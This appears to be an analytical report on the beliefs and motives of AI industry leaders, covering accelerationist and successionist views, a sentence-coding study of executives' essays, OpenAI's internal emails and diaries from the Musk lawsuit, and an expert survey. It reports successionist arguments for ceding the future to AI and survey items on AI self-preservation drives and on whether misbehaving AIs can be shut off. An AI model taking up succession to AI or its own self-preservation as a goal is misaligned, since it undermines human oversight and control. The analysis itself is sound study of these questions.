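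Andreessen takes the phrase "techno-capital machine" from the British philosopher Nick Land. In the 1990s Land described markets and technology as a single, self-reinforcing process that escapes human control. He wrote in a 1994 essay, "Meltdown", that "nothing human makes it out of the near-future". Andreessen also describes a self-reinforcing process, but says the machine "works for us". He does not explain why it would continue to do so if it no longer depended on people.

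The founders of effective accelerationism, or e/acc, stayed closer to Land's ideas. Most of the movement's first writers were anonymous, including those who posted as Beff Jezos and bayeslord. In December 2023 Forbes identified Beff Jezos as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google and had founded Extropic, a company that designs AI hardware. Like Andreessen, he therefore had a financial stake in AI as well as an ideological one.

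In July 2022 the two accounts posted "Notes on e/acc principles and tenets", which draws on the physicist Jeremy England's theory that matter exposed to a source of energy tends to arrange itself to absorb and dissipate more of it. They argued that living things do this well and intelligent ones do it better, and they counted capitalism as a form of intelligence. They concluded that the universe favours civilisations that capture ever more energy, and that people should help this along.

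Even if the physics is right, it only describes what tends to happen. People routinely resist natural tendencies, for example by treating infections, so the writers need a separate reason to think this one is good. They also declared no special attachment to biological life, whereas Andreessen insists that technology serves humanity. He still named both accounts, along with Land, among the "patron saints" of techno-optimism. The list also includes John Galt, a character in a novel, so it is poor evidence that Andreessen shares all its members' views.

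Andreessen still seems committed to the manifesto. Horowitz and Andreessen (2026) reposted a conversation about it on their firm's website on 1 January 2026, more than two years after it first aired.

### Successionists

Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, has openly stated the successionist view. In a 2023 talk, he urged people to prepare for succession to AI instead of resisting it. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that no government or shared opinion unites humanity, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, that they will not stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain power and resources over time. He concluded that succession, either to AI or to people enhanced by it, is inevitable.

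All four steps are forecasts, and someone who expects AI to kill everyone could accept most of them. It is Sutton's attitude to the result that makes him a successionist. He suggested that people could think of AIs as their offspring and be proud of them, but said that this was a choice and that others might be horrified. His first step is the easiest for his opponents to attack, because countries that disagree about nearly everything can still sign a treaty on one subject.

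Larry Page's views are known mainly through other people. In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark recalled hearing Page argue with Musk that digital life was the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution, and that the outcome would almost certainly be good if people let digital minds be free. Tegmark also recalled the charge of speciesism that Leahy mentions. Page probably said something of the kind, since both Tegmark and Musk report it. But Musk later competed with Google, and a remark in a late-night argument may be less considered than an essay. Page has published no statement of his own to check these accounts against.

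### Google's chief executive, 2020 and 2025

Nobody writes a manifesto for the corporate profile, so observers must infer it from texts on other subjects. Sundar Pichai, who runs Google and Alphabet, wrote in the Financial Times in January 2020 that AI needed regulation. He argued that earlier technologies had caused harm as well as benefits, that AI could also cause harm through fake videos or misused facial recognition, and that companies could not leave its uses to the market. He wanted rules that were proportionate, consistent across countries and based on existing law where possible.

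In February 2025 Pichai published his remarks to the AI Action Summit in Paris under the title "A golden age of innovation". He presented AI as an enormous opportunity that required investment and supportive policy. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (Pérez-Urbina, 2025) quotes these remarks alongside a 2020 text in which Pichai wanted regulators to "consider safety, explainability, fairness and accountability". In the 2025 remarks he wanted policy that addressed risks "without stymying innovation, progress and the positive impacts".

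Google's position had changed too. In early 2020 it was a leader in AI research, and the European Union was preparing rules that would affect it. By 2025 it was trying to catch up with ChatGPT, and a week before the second text Alphabet had announced that it would spend about $75 billion that year, much of it on AI infrastructure. It made commercial sense for Google to ask for consistent rules in 2020 and light ones in 2025. But an analyst could have explained the opposite requests just as easily in hindsight, so the two texts illustrate the corporate profile without testing it.

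### Scoring 14 texts

Pérez-Urbina tried to make such comparisons systematic. He looked for what he calls the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine, an excessive and often uncritical trust in technology as the way to solve social problems. This category overlaps with both the utopian and accelerationist profiles.

He identified 19 people with power over AI: 11 chief executives, three chief technology officers and five managing partners of investment firms. They came from the five companies with the largest shares of the generative AI market, large venture capital firms that had invested in OpenAI or Anthropic, and Nvidia, with Zuckerberg and Musk added for their influence. He then searched for blog posts, opinion articles and book chapters of at least 750 words published since 2017, and found 32. From these he chose two texts each by the seven people who had written most and most often: Altman, Amodei,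 Andreessen, Pichai, the investors Vinod Khosla and Hemant Taneja, and Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI.

Musk and Hassabis had published nothing that met the criteria, and Zuckerberg was not in the final group, so the results describe only executives who write essays.

Pérez-Urbina marked individual sentences with codes for four components of the doctrine. Codes that he considered central have a weight of 2.

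| Component | Codes with weight 2 | Codes with weight 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tech goggles | None | Framing social issues as technical; putting efficiency first; assuming that a technical fix gives the best social outcome |
| Solutionism | Assuming that a complex issue is a single problem | Preferring narrow solutions; introducing them quickly without scrutiny |
| Techno-chauvinism | Technology is always the answer; technology drives progress | Technology is more objective than the alternatives |
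| Cult of technology | Utopian future; near-magical power; undervaluing other solutions | None |

Ten more codes record how an author responds to worries about AI. Dismissing a worry, playing it down or proposing a technical solution adds 2 to the favourable side, while refuting it or mentioning that other people hold it adds 1. Acknowledging a risk in the author's own voice adds 1 to the critical side, and proposing a solution that is not mainly technical adds 2. Explicit contradictions of the doctrine also count as critical. All counts are per 1,000 words.

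The adherence score is the favourable total minus the critical total. The balance score is the smaller of the two totals divided by their sum, so it ranges from 0 for a one-sided text to 0.5 for an evenly divided one.

In Pérez-Urbina's example, a text of 2,000 words has six sentences that present technology as the driver of progress and four that put efficiency first. These rates, 3 and 2 per 1,000 words, are weighted by 2 and 1 to give 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 8. Favourable responses to worries add 2, for a favourable total of 10. The critical total is 1 + 4 = 5. Adherence is 10 − 5 = 5 and balance is 5/15, or about 0.33, so the text is favourable to the doctrine but moderately balanced.

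The scores depend heavily on the weights. If the code for progress had a weight of 1, the same text would have a favourable total of 7, and its adherence would fall from 5 to 2. Pérez-Urbina justifies the weights by how central or forceful he thinks each kind of statement is. He did the coding alone, so nobody knows how often a second reader would have marked the same sentences. He presents the scores as guides to closer reading, not as measurements of what anyone believes.

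The way the scheme scores responses to worries is also a problem. An author scores as more devoted to technology for correctly refuting a false alarm or for proposing technical research to keep AI under control. Much of Anthropic's safety work is such research, and Amodei might advocate it because he is afraid, yet the scheme counts it as faith in technology.

### What the scores show

The typical text leaned moderately towards the doctrine, but the authors varied widely. Both of Andreessen's texts were strongly favourable and one-sided. Amodei's 2023 statement on Anthropic's safety policy was at the other extreme and heavily critical. Pérez-Urbina classed *Machines of Loving Grace* and an article by Suleyman as "benign techno-optimism", which combines high hopes with serious attention to laws and institutions. This broadly agrees with the earlier distinction between Amodei and Andreessen,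 although Pérez-Urbina reached it by counting sentences.

In ten of the 14 texts, the author promised a near-utopian future and presented technology as the main or inevitable driver of progress. The combination is persuasive because it makes AI sound desirable and unstoppable. It also makes the ideological profiles harder to tell apart, since Altman and Andreessen both use it.

In 13 texts the author acknowledged some risk but then returned to favouring technology, for instance by offering a technical remedy or arguing that the benefits justified the danger. The exception was Andreessen, who acknowledged no concerns in his manifesto. Pérez-Urbina regards the pattern as insidious because readers learn from it that the cure for harmful technology is more technology. But he found it even in the texts he considers critical or benign, so it does not show whether an admission is token or sincere.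 Most people who write about a danger also suggest what to do about it, and technology is what these authors know best.

His close reading of Altman misquotes "The Intelligence Age" as promising shared prosperity "to an unimaginable degree today", and draws attention to the contrast between "today" and "the future". Altman wrote "to a degree that seems unimaginable today". There, "today" describes what people can imagine, not when the prosperity arrives, so the contrast largely disappears. The sentence is still utopian, and the error does not affect the coding of the other texts.

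### Three manifestos and four questions

Oldenburg and Papyshev used fewer texts and no scores. They chose one document to represent each of three groups: a statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded, for people worried about extinction; Andreessen's manifesto for accelerationists; and the research philosophy of Gebru's institute, DAIR, for critics of AI's present-day harms. They asked four questions of each document. What future does the author want? Who wins and loses, and which values count? How does AI fit into the history of science and technology? Is the outcome inevitable, or can people change it?

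The texts differ sharply on the first three questions. MIRI wants survival and international control, Andreessen wants abundance through free markets, and DAIR wants communities to shape technology and to be able to refuse it. Only DAIR's text treats not building something as a good outcome in itself.

On the fourth question, Oldenburg and Papyshev found a shared determinism. MIRI expects catastrophe, Andreessen expects prosperity and DAIR expects deeper inequality. But determinism is a poor label for these predictions, because each depends on whether people do what its author recommends, which implies that people can change the outcome. The label fits Andreessen best, since he thinks that markets and technology reliably bring progress if nobody obstructs them.

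The two researchers describe their work as a snapshot. One text can show that a position exists and how its parts connect, but not how many people in a group hold it. They chose Andreessen partly because accelerationists have few formal organisations. His manifesto is pro-human, so it would give a misleading picture of e/acc's founders. None of the three documents came from a frontier lab, so the study contains no example of the utopian profile.

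### Changed minds or changed audiences

Pérez-Urbina also found that five of his seven authors became more favourable to the doctrine between their first and second texts, and four of those also became less balanced. He links this shift to the period after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, when AI improved quickly, investment surged and American politicians began to talk more about competing with China. He suggests that some executives were also reacting against the earlier emphasis on safety.

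The evidence for a shift is weak. If each author had been equally likely to move either way, five or more of the seven would have moved in the favourable direction 23% of the time by chance. Only Khosla and Pichai have one text from before ChatGPT's release and one from after. Taneja wrote both of his texts before the release, and the other four authors wrote both of theirs after it.

Pérez-Urbina also reports that four of the five texts with the most "cult of technology" language came from the later period. Chance alone would put three or four there, because ten of the 14 texts in the collection date from that period. All five of the most solutionist texts also came from the later period, which would happen by chance about one time in eight.

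If the change is real, the writers may have changed their minds. Khosla is the most plausible example. He wrote a balanced article in 2017 and a strongly favourable one in 2024. In between, the technology went from a research curiosity to something hundreds of millions of people used, which could have made a reasonable person more hopeful. But his firm also invested in OpenAI in 2019, so he had a financial reason for optimism as well as new evidence.

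The other explanation is that they were addressing different people. Altman's score jumped between July and September 2024, and few people change their worldview in two months. The July text was a Washington Post article about whether democracies or authoritarian states would control AI, and the September text was "The Intelligence Age". Two of his texts from 2025 contain both hope and concern, in an order that suits their readers. In May, he told the Senate Commerce Committee in written testimony that AGI would not reach its full potential "unless it's safe" and described OpenAI's efforts to test its models. In June, he opened *The Gentle Singularity* by announcing that "the takeoff has started", but later in the essay he asked for a solution to the problem of aligning AI with what people want.

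Amodei's case is even clearer, because he announced the change of emphasis. His critical text was a speech to the 2023 AI Safety Summit, where governments had gathered to discuss dangers. In his hopeful essay, he told readers that he was making an exception and would probably continue to talk mostly about risks. He did so in January 2026 in "The Adolescence of Technology", whose warnings included massive job losses, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). A reader who had scored only the first two texts would have concluded that he was becoming less afraid of AI, and would have taken the third for a reversal.

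Changes in audience explain more of the shift between these authors' texts than changes in conviction do. Pérez-Urbina cautions that one author's texts may differ because they have different purposes and readers. For Pichai, the two explanations cannot be separated, because his audience, his company's position and the technology all changed over five years.

Claims that AI leaders repeat to different audiences are better evidence of what they believe, so Amodei's and Altman's forecasts are a firmer basis for a profile than the tone of any one essay. In 2024 Amodei thought that powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026. In January 2026 he wrote that, if progress continued at the same rate, AI could not be more than a few years from surpassing people at essentially everything. In a later essay, he expected this to happen if the trend held for "only a year or two longer". Altman has been similarly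 consistent about superintelligence. Fortune (2026) reported that by July 2026 he was thinking, for the first time in more than a decade, about what would come after it.

### How Amodei describes himself

AFP's guide places Amodei among the doomers, but he had already rejected that label in *Machines of Loving Grace*. He wrote that people sometimes take him for a pessimist or "doomer" because he talks so much about risk, but that he does not think AI will be mostly bad. He explained that one of his main reasons for focusing on the risks is that they are the only obstacle to a fundamentally good future.

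A chief executive who sells AI has an obvious reason to reject the label, so the denial is weak evidence on its own. The detailed case for medical progress in the rest of the essay supports the denial better.

His estimate of a 10% to 25% chance of catastrophe fits both descriptions. It is alarming enough to explain AFP's label, but it also means he thinks a catastrophe will probably not happen.

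The essay is less clear about how much Amodei would let AI decide, because readers with opposite opinions of him could both quote it. He wrote that AI might make legal decisions more impartial, but added that he was not suggesting "that we literally replace judges with AI systems". He was less guarded about the economy. Among several possible arrangements for a distant future, he mentioned an economy of AI systems that would distribute resources to people based on the systems' judgement of what made sense to reward, which would ultimately derive from human values.

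Amodei offered that idea as one speculation among several, alongside a universal basic income, and warned that all of them had many possible problems. He also wrote that society would need a broader conversation about how to organise the economy, which leaves the choice to people. A critic could call the idea a plan for AI to rule over people's incomes, but these passages support only the claim that he is willing to imagine AI making some very large decisions, not that he wants people to give up the right to overrule it.

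## Private records: emails, diaries and testimony from OpenAI's history

OpenAI's founders wrote their early emails for one another, and Brockman kept a journal for himself, whereas AI leaders write their essays for the public. Many of these private documents became public because Musk sued OpenAI, Altman, Brockman and Microsoft in 2024. The trial ran in Oakland, California, from 27 April to 18 May 2026, and several of the writers had to answer questions about the documents under oath.

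### The lawsuit and its documents

Musk donated $38 million to OpenAI in its first years. He accused Altman and Brockman of breaching a charitable trust and enriching themselves, and Microsoft of helping them. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that he wanted $150 billion in damages to go to charity and OpenAI's for-profit structure to be broken up. A year before the trial, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers called it "a toss-up" whether a charitable trust had ever existed, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*.

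The nine jurors took two hours to find that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing. Their finding was only advisory, but Judge Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The court did not decide whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its mission, so the verdict doesn't support either side's account of the leaders' motives. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

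Lawyers on each side chose exhibits that would help them win. Musk's lawyers, for example, quoted him from a September 2017 call as wanting OpenAI to remain an "essentially philanthropic endeavor". OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) includes longer notes of the call, in which Musk asked how to move from a nonprofit to something philanthropic that was also a "B-corp or C-corp", two kinds of for-profit company. He added that they must "not lose moral high ground". But OpenAI was selective too. It printed long passages from Brockman's journal but left out the lines about getting rich that Musk's lawyers read to the jury.

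The records also cover only one firm, so they are no guide to whether the founders of DeepMind or Anthropic had similar conversations.

### Founding a rival to Google

*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes an email of 25 May 2015 in which Altman told Musk he thought it was almost definitely impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. He added that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". The actor in the earlier decision example reasons the same way, building because a rival will build otherwise. Altman did not explain why a new lab would be safer than Google, though a month later he proposed that safety should be "a first-class requirement".

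Musk's fear was more personal. He suggested calling the new lab "Freemind", in contrast to what he saw as the wish of Google's DeepMind for a single ring to rule them all. In an email included in The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), he wrote that if he really believed AI might be the biggest near-term threat to humanity's existence, "action should follow belief". In February 2016 he told Brockman that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress".

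These emails are evidence of two motives, a mission to make AI safe and rivalry with Google. For Musk the two were nearly the same because he held the dominance view. Market position explains little here because OpenAI had no product, customers or sales to protect in 2015. This supports Leahy's claim that economics alone cannot explain why people entered the race.

The mission was also useful for recruiting. OpenAI's public announcement promised research free from any need to make money, and while they were drafting it, Musk told Altman that the whole point of the release was to attract talent. The pay figures are better evidence of whether the recruits believed in the mission. In February 2016 Brockman listed the founding team's salary as $275,000, plus stock in Y Combinator, which Altman then ran. One founding researcher, Wojciech Zaremba, had turned down a verbal offer from Facebook of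 about $1.25 million a year. Altman had slightly reduced the financial sacrifice by raising everyone's pay when he heard that DeepMind planned to make counteroffers.

OpenAI's openness had a similar double purpose. In January 2016 Hassabis wrote to Musk that releasing AI research to everyone was dangerous. Sutskever told his colleagues that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI, but that sharing everything was the right strategy for now "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup". Two months later, in a draft answer to a Wired fact-checker, Brockman also wrote that giving research away might not be best in the long run, but he did not mention recruitment. The founders were therefore fairly honest in public that they might become less open, but less honest about why they were sharing their research in the meantime.

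### Who would control AGI

By 2017 OpenAI's researchers had concluded that progress depended on computing power. In July, Sutskever estimated that AGI could ultimately require up to $10 billion of hardware, far more than the lab's donors were giving. Musk had already written to colleagues at another of his companies that making OpenAI a nonprofit might have been a mistake, because it created less urgency. That summer he, Brockman and Sutskever came to favour a for-profit company, and in September Musk had one registered.

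Their talks broke down over control. Brockman and Sutskever drew up a share table that gave Musk 51.2% and the other three founders 11.01% each. Musk wanted to appoint four directors and wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", though he expected this to change quickly. According to OpenAI (2024), he said he did not care about equity for himself but needed $80 billion for a city on Mars. Shivon Zilis, his liaison with the lab, reported that the others' one non-negotiable condition was that no single person should have absolute control of AGI.

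On 20 September Brockman and Sutskever emailed Musk and Altman. They told Musk that the proposed structure would let him become a dictator if he chose to, and that OpenAI existed partly to prevent an "AGI dictatorship", which they and Musk feared Hassabis might create. They asked Altman whether AGI was truly his main motivation, and why he wanted so much to be chief executive, since his stated reasons kept changing. They also admitted that they had let the prospect of a financial return in two or three years influence their decisions, and that they had neglected the question of control because their own shares seemed good enough.

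Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough. He said he would stop funding OpenAI unless they firmly committed to staying, or he was "just being a fool" who paid for their startup. In August he had already told his money manager to keep withholding a quarterly $5 million donation.

Brockman and Sutskever's confession about money is better evidence of their motives than their warning about dictatorship. They were negotiating over Musk's powers, so the warning was clearly useful to them, but admitting to greed weakened their position. Still, they wanted to keep Musk as a partner, and a show of honesty might have helped.

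At the trial, Altman said the founders did not think any one person should control AGI, however good that person's intentions. According to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, he also recalled asking what would happen to Musk's control after Musk died, and Musk answering that perhaps it should pass to his children. The 2017 emails confirm that Brockman and Sutskever worried about one-man control at the time. They give less support to Altman, who was competing with Musk for the top job.

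### Brockman's journal

Brockman's journal is the closest thing to a record of motive that was not written for an audience. In 2017 he asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Musk's lawyer put that line to him in court, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026). In another entry Brockman wrote that perhaps they should just "flip to a for profit", and that making the money for themselves sounded great. The Republic reports that Gonzalez Rogers cited the journal when she explained why the case should go to trial.

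The two sides fought most over Brockman's diary entry of 6 November 2017. After breakfast with Sutskever, Brockman concluded that they "truly want the b-corp". He wrote that they could not tell Musk they were committed to the nonprofit, because if they converted it three months later "then it was a lie". He admitted that "the true answer is that we want him out". But he also wrote that taking the nonprofit from Musk and converting it without him would be "pretty morally bankrupt".

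Musk's lawyers presented this as evidence of a secret plan. OpenAI replied that Brockman was working out how to avoid deceiving Musk, who wanted a commitment that Brockman and Sutskever never gave. It also pointed out that Brockman ranked a well-funded nonprofit as his second choice, ahead of quitting, and that Sutskever said he could be happy in one. The words fit both readings, since Brockman could have seen that what he wanted would be dishonest and still looked for a way to get it.

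In one year, Brockman wanted a billion dollars, wanted to be rid of Musk, worried about lying to him, and believed he was working to keep AGI out of a dictator's hands. Giving Brockman a single motive means ignoring part of his diary, but the diary does not show which motive mattered most. His stake in OpenAI is now worth almost $30 billion, which proves that he had a large financial interest in the conversion, but he could not have known in 2017 that it would be worth so much.

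### Musk leaves and Microsoft pays

On 31 January 2018 Musk told the others that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". He wanted Tesla, his car company, to fund the work. Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher whom Musk had hired away to Tesla, argued in an email that self-driving cars could make Tesla valuable enough to pay for AI on Google's scale. Brockman replied to Musk that the moral high ground was OpenAI's "biggest tool" and that they should try their best to remain a nonprofit to keep it. Less than three months earlier, he had written in his journal that he wanted the b-corp. His email to Musk also said that potential backers were far keener to invest than to donate.

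Musk left the board in February. OpenAI says he left because he could not get control. Musk said it was because OpenAI could not raise enough money to be a counterweight to Google, and he repeated this that November to Gabe Newell, a video game executive with no part in the quarrel. His repeating it to an outsider makes it more credible that rivalry with Google was a motive, but does not rule out a wish for control. Musk was also competing with OpenAI itself. When Zilis asked whether she should stay close to the lab "to keep info flowing", he told her to stay "close and friendly" while he tried to recruit three or four of its people for Tesla.

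OpenAI created a for-profit arm in 2019, with a cap on investors' returns and the nonprofit in charge. Altman had told Musk the previous August that he did not plan to take equity, because he was not doing this for the money and liked having no conflict of interest. Giving up shares in a company now worth hundreds of billions of dollars was expensive, which counts against a purely financial motive. It is weaker evidence about whether he wanted control, which he kept. He also said he might want equity if OpenAI turned out to be building something valuable that was not AGI.

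Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023, according to Quartz (2026). It received an exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology, a say in major decisions that affected its commercial use, and the right to place 20 of its employees inside the lab. Altman defended the arrangement in a text to Musk in October 2020, saying that he saw no way to compete with DeepMind without many billions of dollars and thought Microsoft could supply them "with the least compromise".

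Microsoft's motive is the easiest to establish. Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v Altman day 9 Microsoft OpenAI witnesses defend evolving partnership* (2026) reports that its chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that his responsibility was to shareholders and that he had negotiated the best deal he could. A January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board set a target return of $92 billion on its $13 billion investment, rising by 20% a year from 2025, according to California Insider's *Microsoft CEO testifies in Oakland trial defends partnership with OpenAI*. Nadella said the return could also have been zero.

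After 2017, the need for capital explains most of OpenAI's structural changes quite well. Any lab trying to keep up with Google would have needed a rich partner, and the partner would have wanted something in return. But the need for capital does not explain why the founders put a nonprofit in charge of the company, or why Altman refused shares.

Musk continued to use the language of the mission in private. In February 2023, when Altman complained about his public attacks, Musk apologised but added that "the fate of civilization is at stake". Altman agreed (Internal Tech Emails, *The fate of civilization is at stake*, 2026). OpenAI says Musk started xAI the next month. According to *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial*, he admitted in court that he did not know what "safety cards" were, although xAI issues them. In February 2025, while his lawsuit was under way, he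 asked Zuckerberg to join him in bidding for OpenAI's intellectual property. Musk's fear of AI is well documented from 2015 onwards, so he probably did not invent it for the lawsuit, but by 2025 his actions could have been those of an ordinary competitor.

### November 2023

The directors' testimony does not fit very well with a common account of Altman's removal, in which safety advocates on OpenAI's board were trying to stop a group of accelerationists.

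On 16 November 2023 four directors signed the document that dismissed Altman: Sutskever, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. Toner testified that there was "no one single cause", but a pattern of behaviour that concerned Altman's honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight (Fortune, 2026). McCauley described "buckets of concerns", including lies, resistance to oversight and complaints from senior staff. Sutskever confirmed that he had written a memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. The board had publicly given Altman's lack of candour as its reason in November 2023, so the directors did not come up with these explanations later.

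Much of Sutskever's material came from Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer. She had put her own complaints to Altman more than a year earlier, in a document dated 30 September 2022. *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026) describes the document. She wrote that constant panic was causing chaos, and that OpenAI talked about focus but tried to do everything fast. The company's main goal was $100 million in revenue, and she described Altman's position as "it didn't matter how we got to this number". She asked him to bring his worries to her directly instead of letting her hear them from others. In her deposition she stood by the criticisms and called them "completely management related".

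Murati complained about speed, which she attributed to a sales target and a disorganised boss. An employee of any fast-growing software company might have written much of the document. Nothing in it suggests that Altman valued faster progress for its own sake.

Some of the complaints about Altman did concern safety. Murati testified that he had falsely told her that OpenAI's lawyers had excused a new model from review by its deployment safety board, according to Peters (2026). Sutskever's memo also charged Altman with creating an environment not conducive to safe AGI. During the crisis, Murati told Altman that the directors did not care if everyone quit and just did not want his "hand on agi". A board responsible for safe AGI has to rely on what the chief executive tells it, so his dishonesty would have been a safety problem even if he had shared the directors' views about the pace of development.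 Still, such a board might have kept an accelerationist who was honest with it and dismissed a more cautious chief executive who lied, which is the opposite of what the usual account predicts.

Altman's return is even harder to explain by ideology. Microsoft offered to hire OpenAI's staff, and more than 750 of them signed a letter threatening to leave. Five days after dismissing Altman, the board reinstated him, with Sutskever voting in favour. Sutskever testified that he had feared the upheaval would destroy OpenAI, and called his reversal "a Hail Mary". Murati was the first to sign the staff letter, and she texted Nadella that they must not lose researchers "to Demis or Elon". Toner complained that Murati had waited to see which way the wind would blow without realising "that she was the wind". Nadella said that nobody had explained the dismissal to him, and called the episode "amateur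 city". According to The American Bazaar, he feared that a mass departure would hurt both OpenAI and Microsoft.

A forecaster who knew that Sutskever cared deeply about safety might have predicted his first vote but not his second. The second would have been easier to predict for someone who knew that the staff could all move to Microsoft and that rivals were eager to recruit them.

The conduct that followed fits a commercial motive better than a mission. Sutskever left in May 2024, and OpenAI soon disbanded the team that worked on keeping very powerful AI under control, which he had considered its most important team for the long term. Rosie Campbell, a witness called by Musk's lawyers, worked on another safety team that OpenAI dissolved later that year. Piedmont Exedra reports that she had watched the company turn from research towards products. When OpenAI's side asked her about its need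 for computing power, she agreed that commercial products required it but said that the mission did not necessarily. The founders had thought in 2017 that the mission did require it, so her answer may reflect a disagreement about how to achieve the mission as well as a change of purpose.

### The price of AGI

OpenAI's contracts with Microsoft also show how its purpose changed. The original terms gave Microsoft no rights to any technology OpenAI developed after reaching AGI. This protected the mission, since no investor would own the most powerful systems, but it also required the two companies to agree on what AGI was. The table follows the history in Willison's *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026) and adds the 2019 contract from the trial exhibits, as described in The Verge's *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026).

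| Date | Document | How to tell that AGI has arrived |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | OpenAI's charter | Highly autonomous systems outperform people at most economically valuable work |
| 2019 | First Microsoft contract | The same |
| 2023 | Revised agreement, unpublished | Systems can also generate the maximum profits due to early investors, about $100 billion |
| October 2025 | New partnership terms | OpenAI declares it and an independent expert panel confirms it |
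| April 2026 | Revised terms | Apparently irrelevant, since payments no longer depend on OpenAI's technical progress |

The Information, a technology news site, reported the $100 billion figure in December 2024 from documents that OpenAI had given to investors. Calling it OpenAI's definition of AGI, as many people have since done, is not quite right. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes the profit threshold as an addition to the older test of ability, and The Information reported that the systems only had to be capable of earning the money. OpenAI also did not change its charter.

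The addition still reversed the effect of the clause. Under the 2019 contract, AGI would have ended Microsoft's claim however little Microsoft had earned, whereas under the 2023 terms the claim would end only when the technology could earn enough to pay the early investors in full. One innocent explanation is that a contract needs a test both sides can check, and nobody knows how to measure "most economically valuable work". But the companies could have chosen a panel of experts in 2023, as they did two years later, and they instead chose the investors' return, in the year Microsoft put in $10 billion. This is good evidence that the need for money had changed what a term from OpenAI's mission meant in practice, though it is not evidence that anyone at OpenAI had stopped believing in AGI.

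The 2025 restructuring went further in the same direction, removing the cap on Microsoft's returns and giving it rights to technology developed after AGI. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still formally controls the company, but Nadella acknowledged that Microsoft owns more of the company than the foundation does. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side had paid at least $300,000, testified that the nonprofit had given up a great deal without properly valuing what it got in return.

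OpenAI's defence is that the changes served the mission by paying for it. A lawyer for Microsoft put the foundation's stake at $200 billion and asked Schizer whether it could not afford any part of its mission. Schizer answered that it could have had more. Their exchange did not address what the nonprofit had done with its position. Nadella could not name any grant it had made or research it had produced, and he knew of no full-time employee there before March 2026, according to The Next Web's *Nadella feared Microsoft would become the next IBM*.

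## Surveys of and interviews with AI researchers

OpenAI's emails and diaries show how a few founders and directors reasoned, but thousands of researchers and engineers do the work at the leading labs. These employees can sway a board, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023, and their politics can help predict a firm's conduct. If they think differently from their leaders, a profile of the leader may be a poor guide to how the firm will behave.

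### Tools and agents

Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) during a fellowship on AI safety in Cambridge. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and about one in ten replied. The mailing also went to doctoral students, a few LinkedIn contacts and members of the fellowship, and the fellowship members make up most of the safety researchers in the sample. The published percentages fit about 86 respondents better than 111, probably because some people dropped out partway through the survey. If there were 86 respondents, 57 were academics, 14 worked in industry and 8 were safety researchers.

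Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Respondents said how well they knew four concepts from ordinary machine learning and four from safety research. They also rated nine statements, which Field had drawn from 42 earlier interviews with experts, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives the average ratings for six of these statements.

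| Statement | Share who agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Drives for self-preservation will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
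| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

People who agreed with one of the first three statements tended to agree with the other two, an outlook Field calls "AI as a controllable tool". Those who expected drives for self-preservation to emerge also tended to think that researchers should worry about catastrophe, an outlook Field calls "AI as an uncontrollable agent".

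Outlook was correlated with the preferred pace of AI development. Respondents could say that people should never build AGI, should build it eventually but not soon, should build it soon, or should develop more powerful systems as fast as possible. Those who wanted AGI soon rated the statement about turning AIs off 3.4 on average, and those who never wanted it rated it 1.8. People with the "tool" outlook also knew less about safety research. Among respondents who knew the term "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising AI more capable than its supervisors), 15% thought people could always turn a bad AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

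The clusters group statements, though, and do not divide the respondents into two camps. Since 77% thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% thought such risks were overstated, at least 20% must have held both views.

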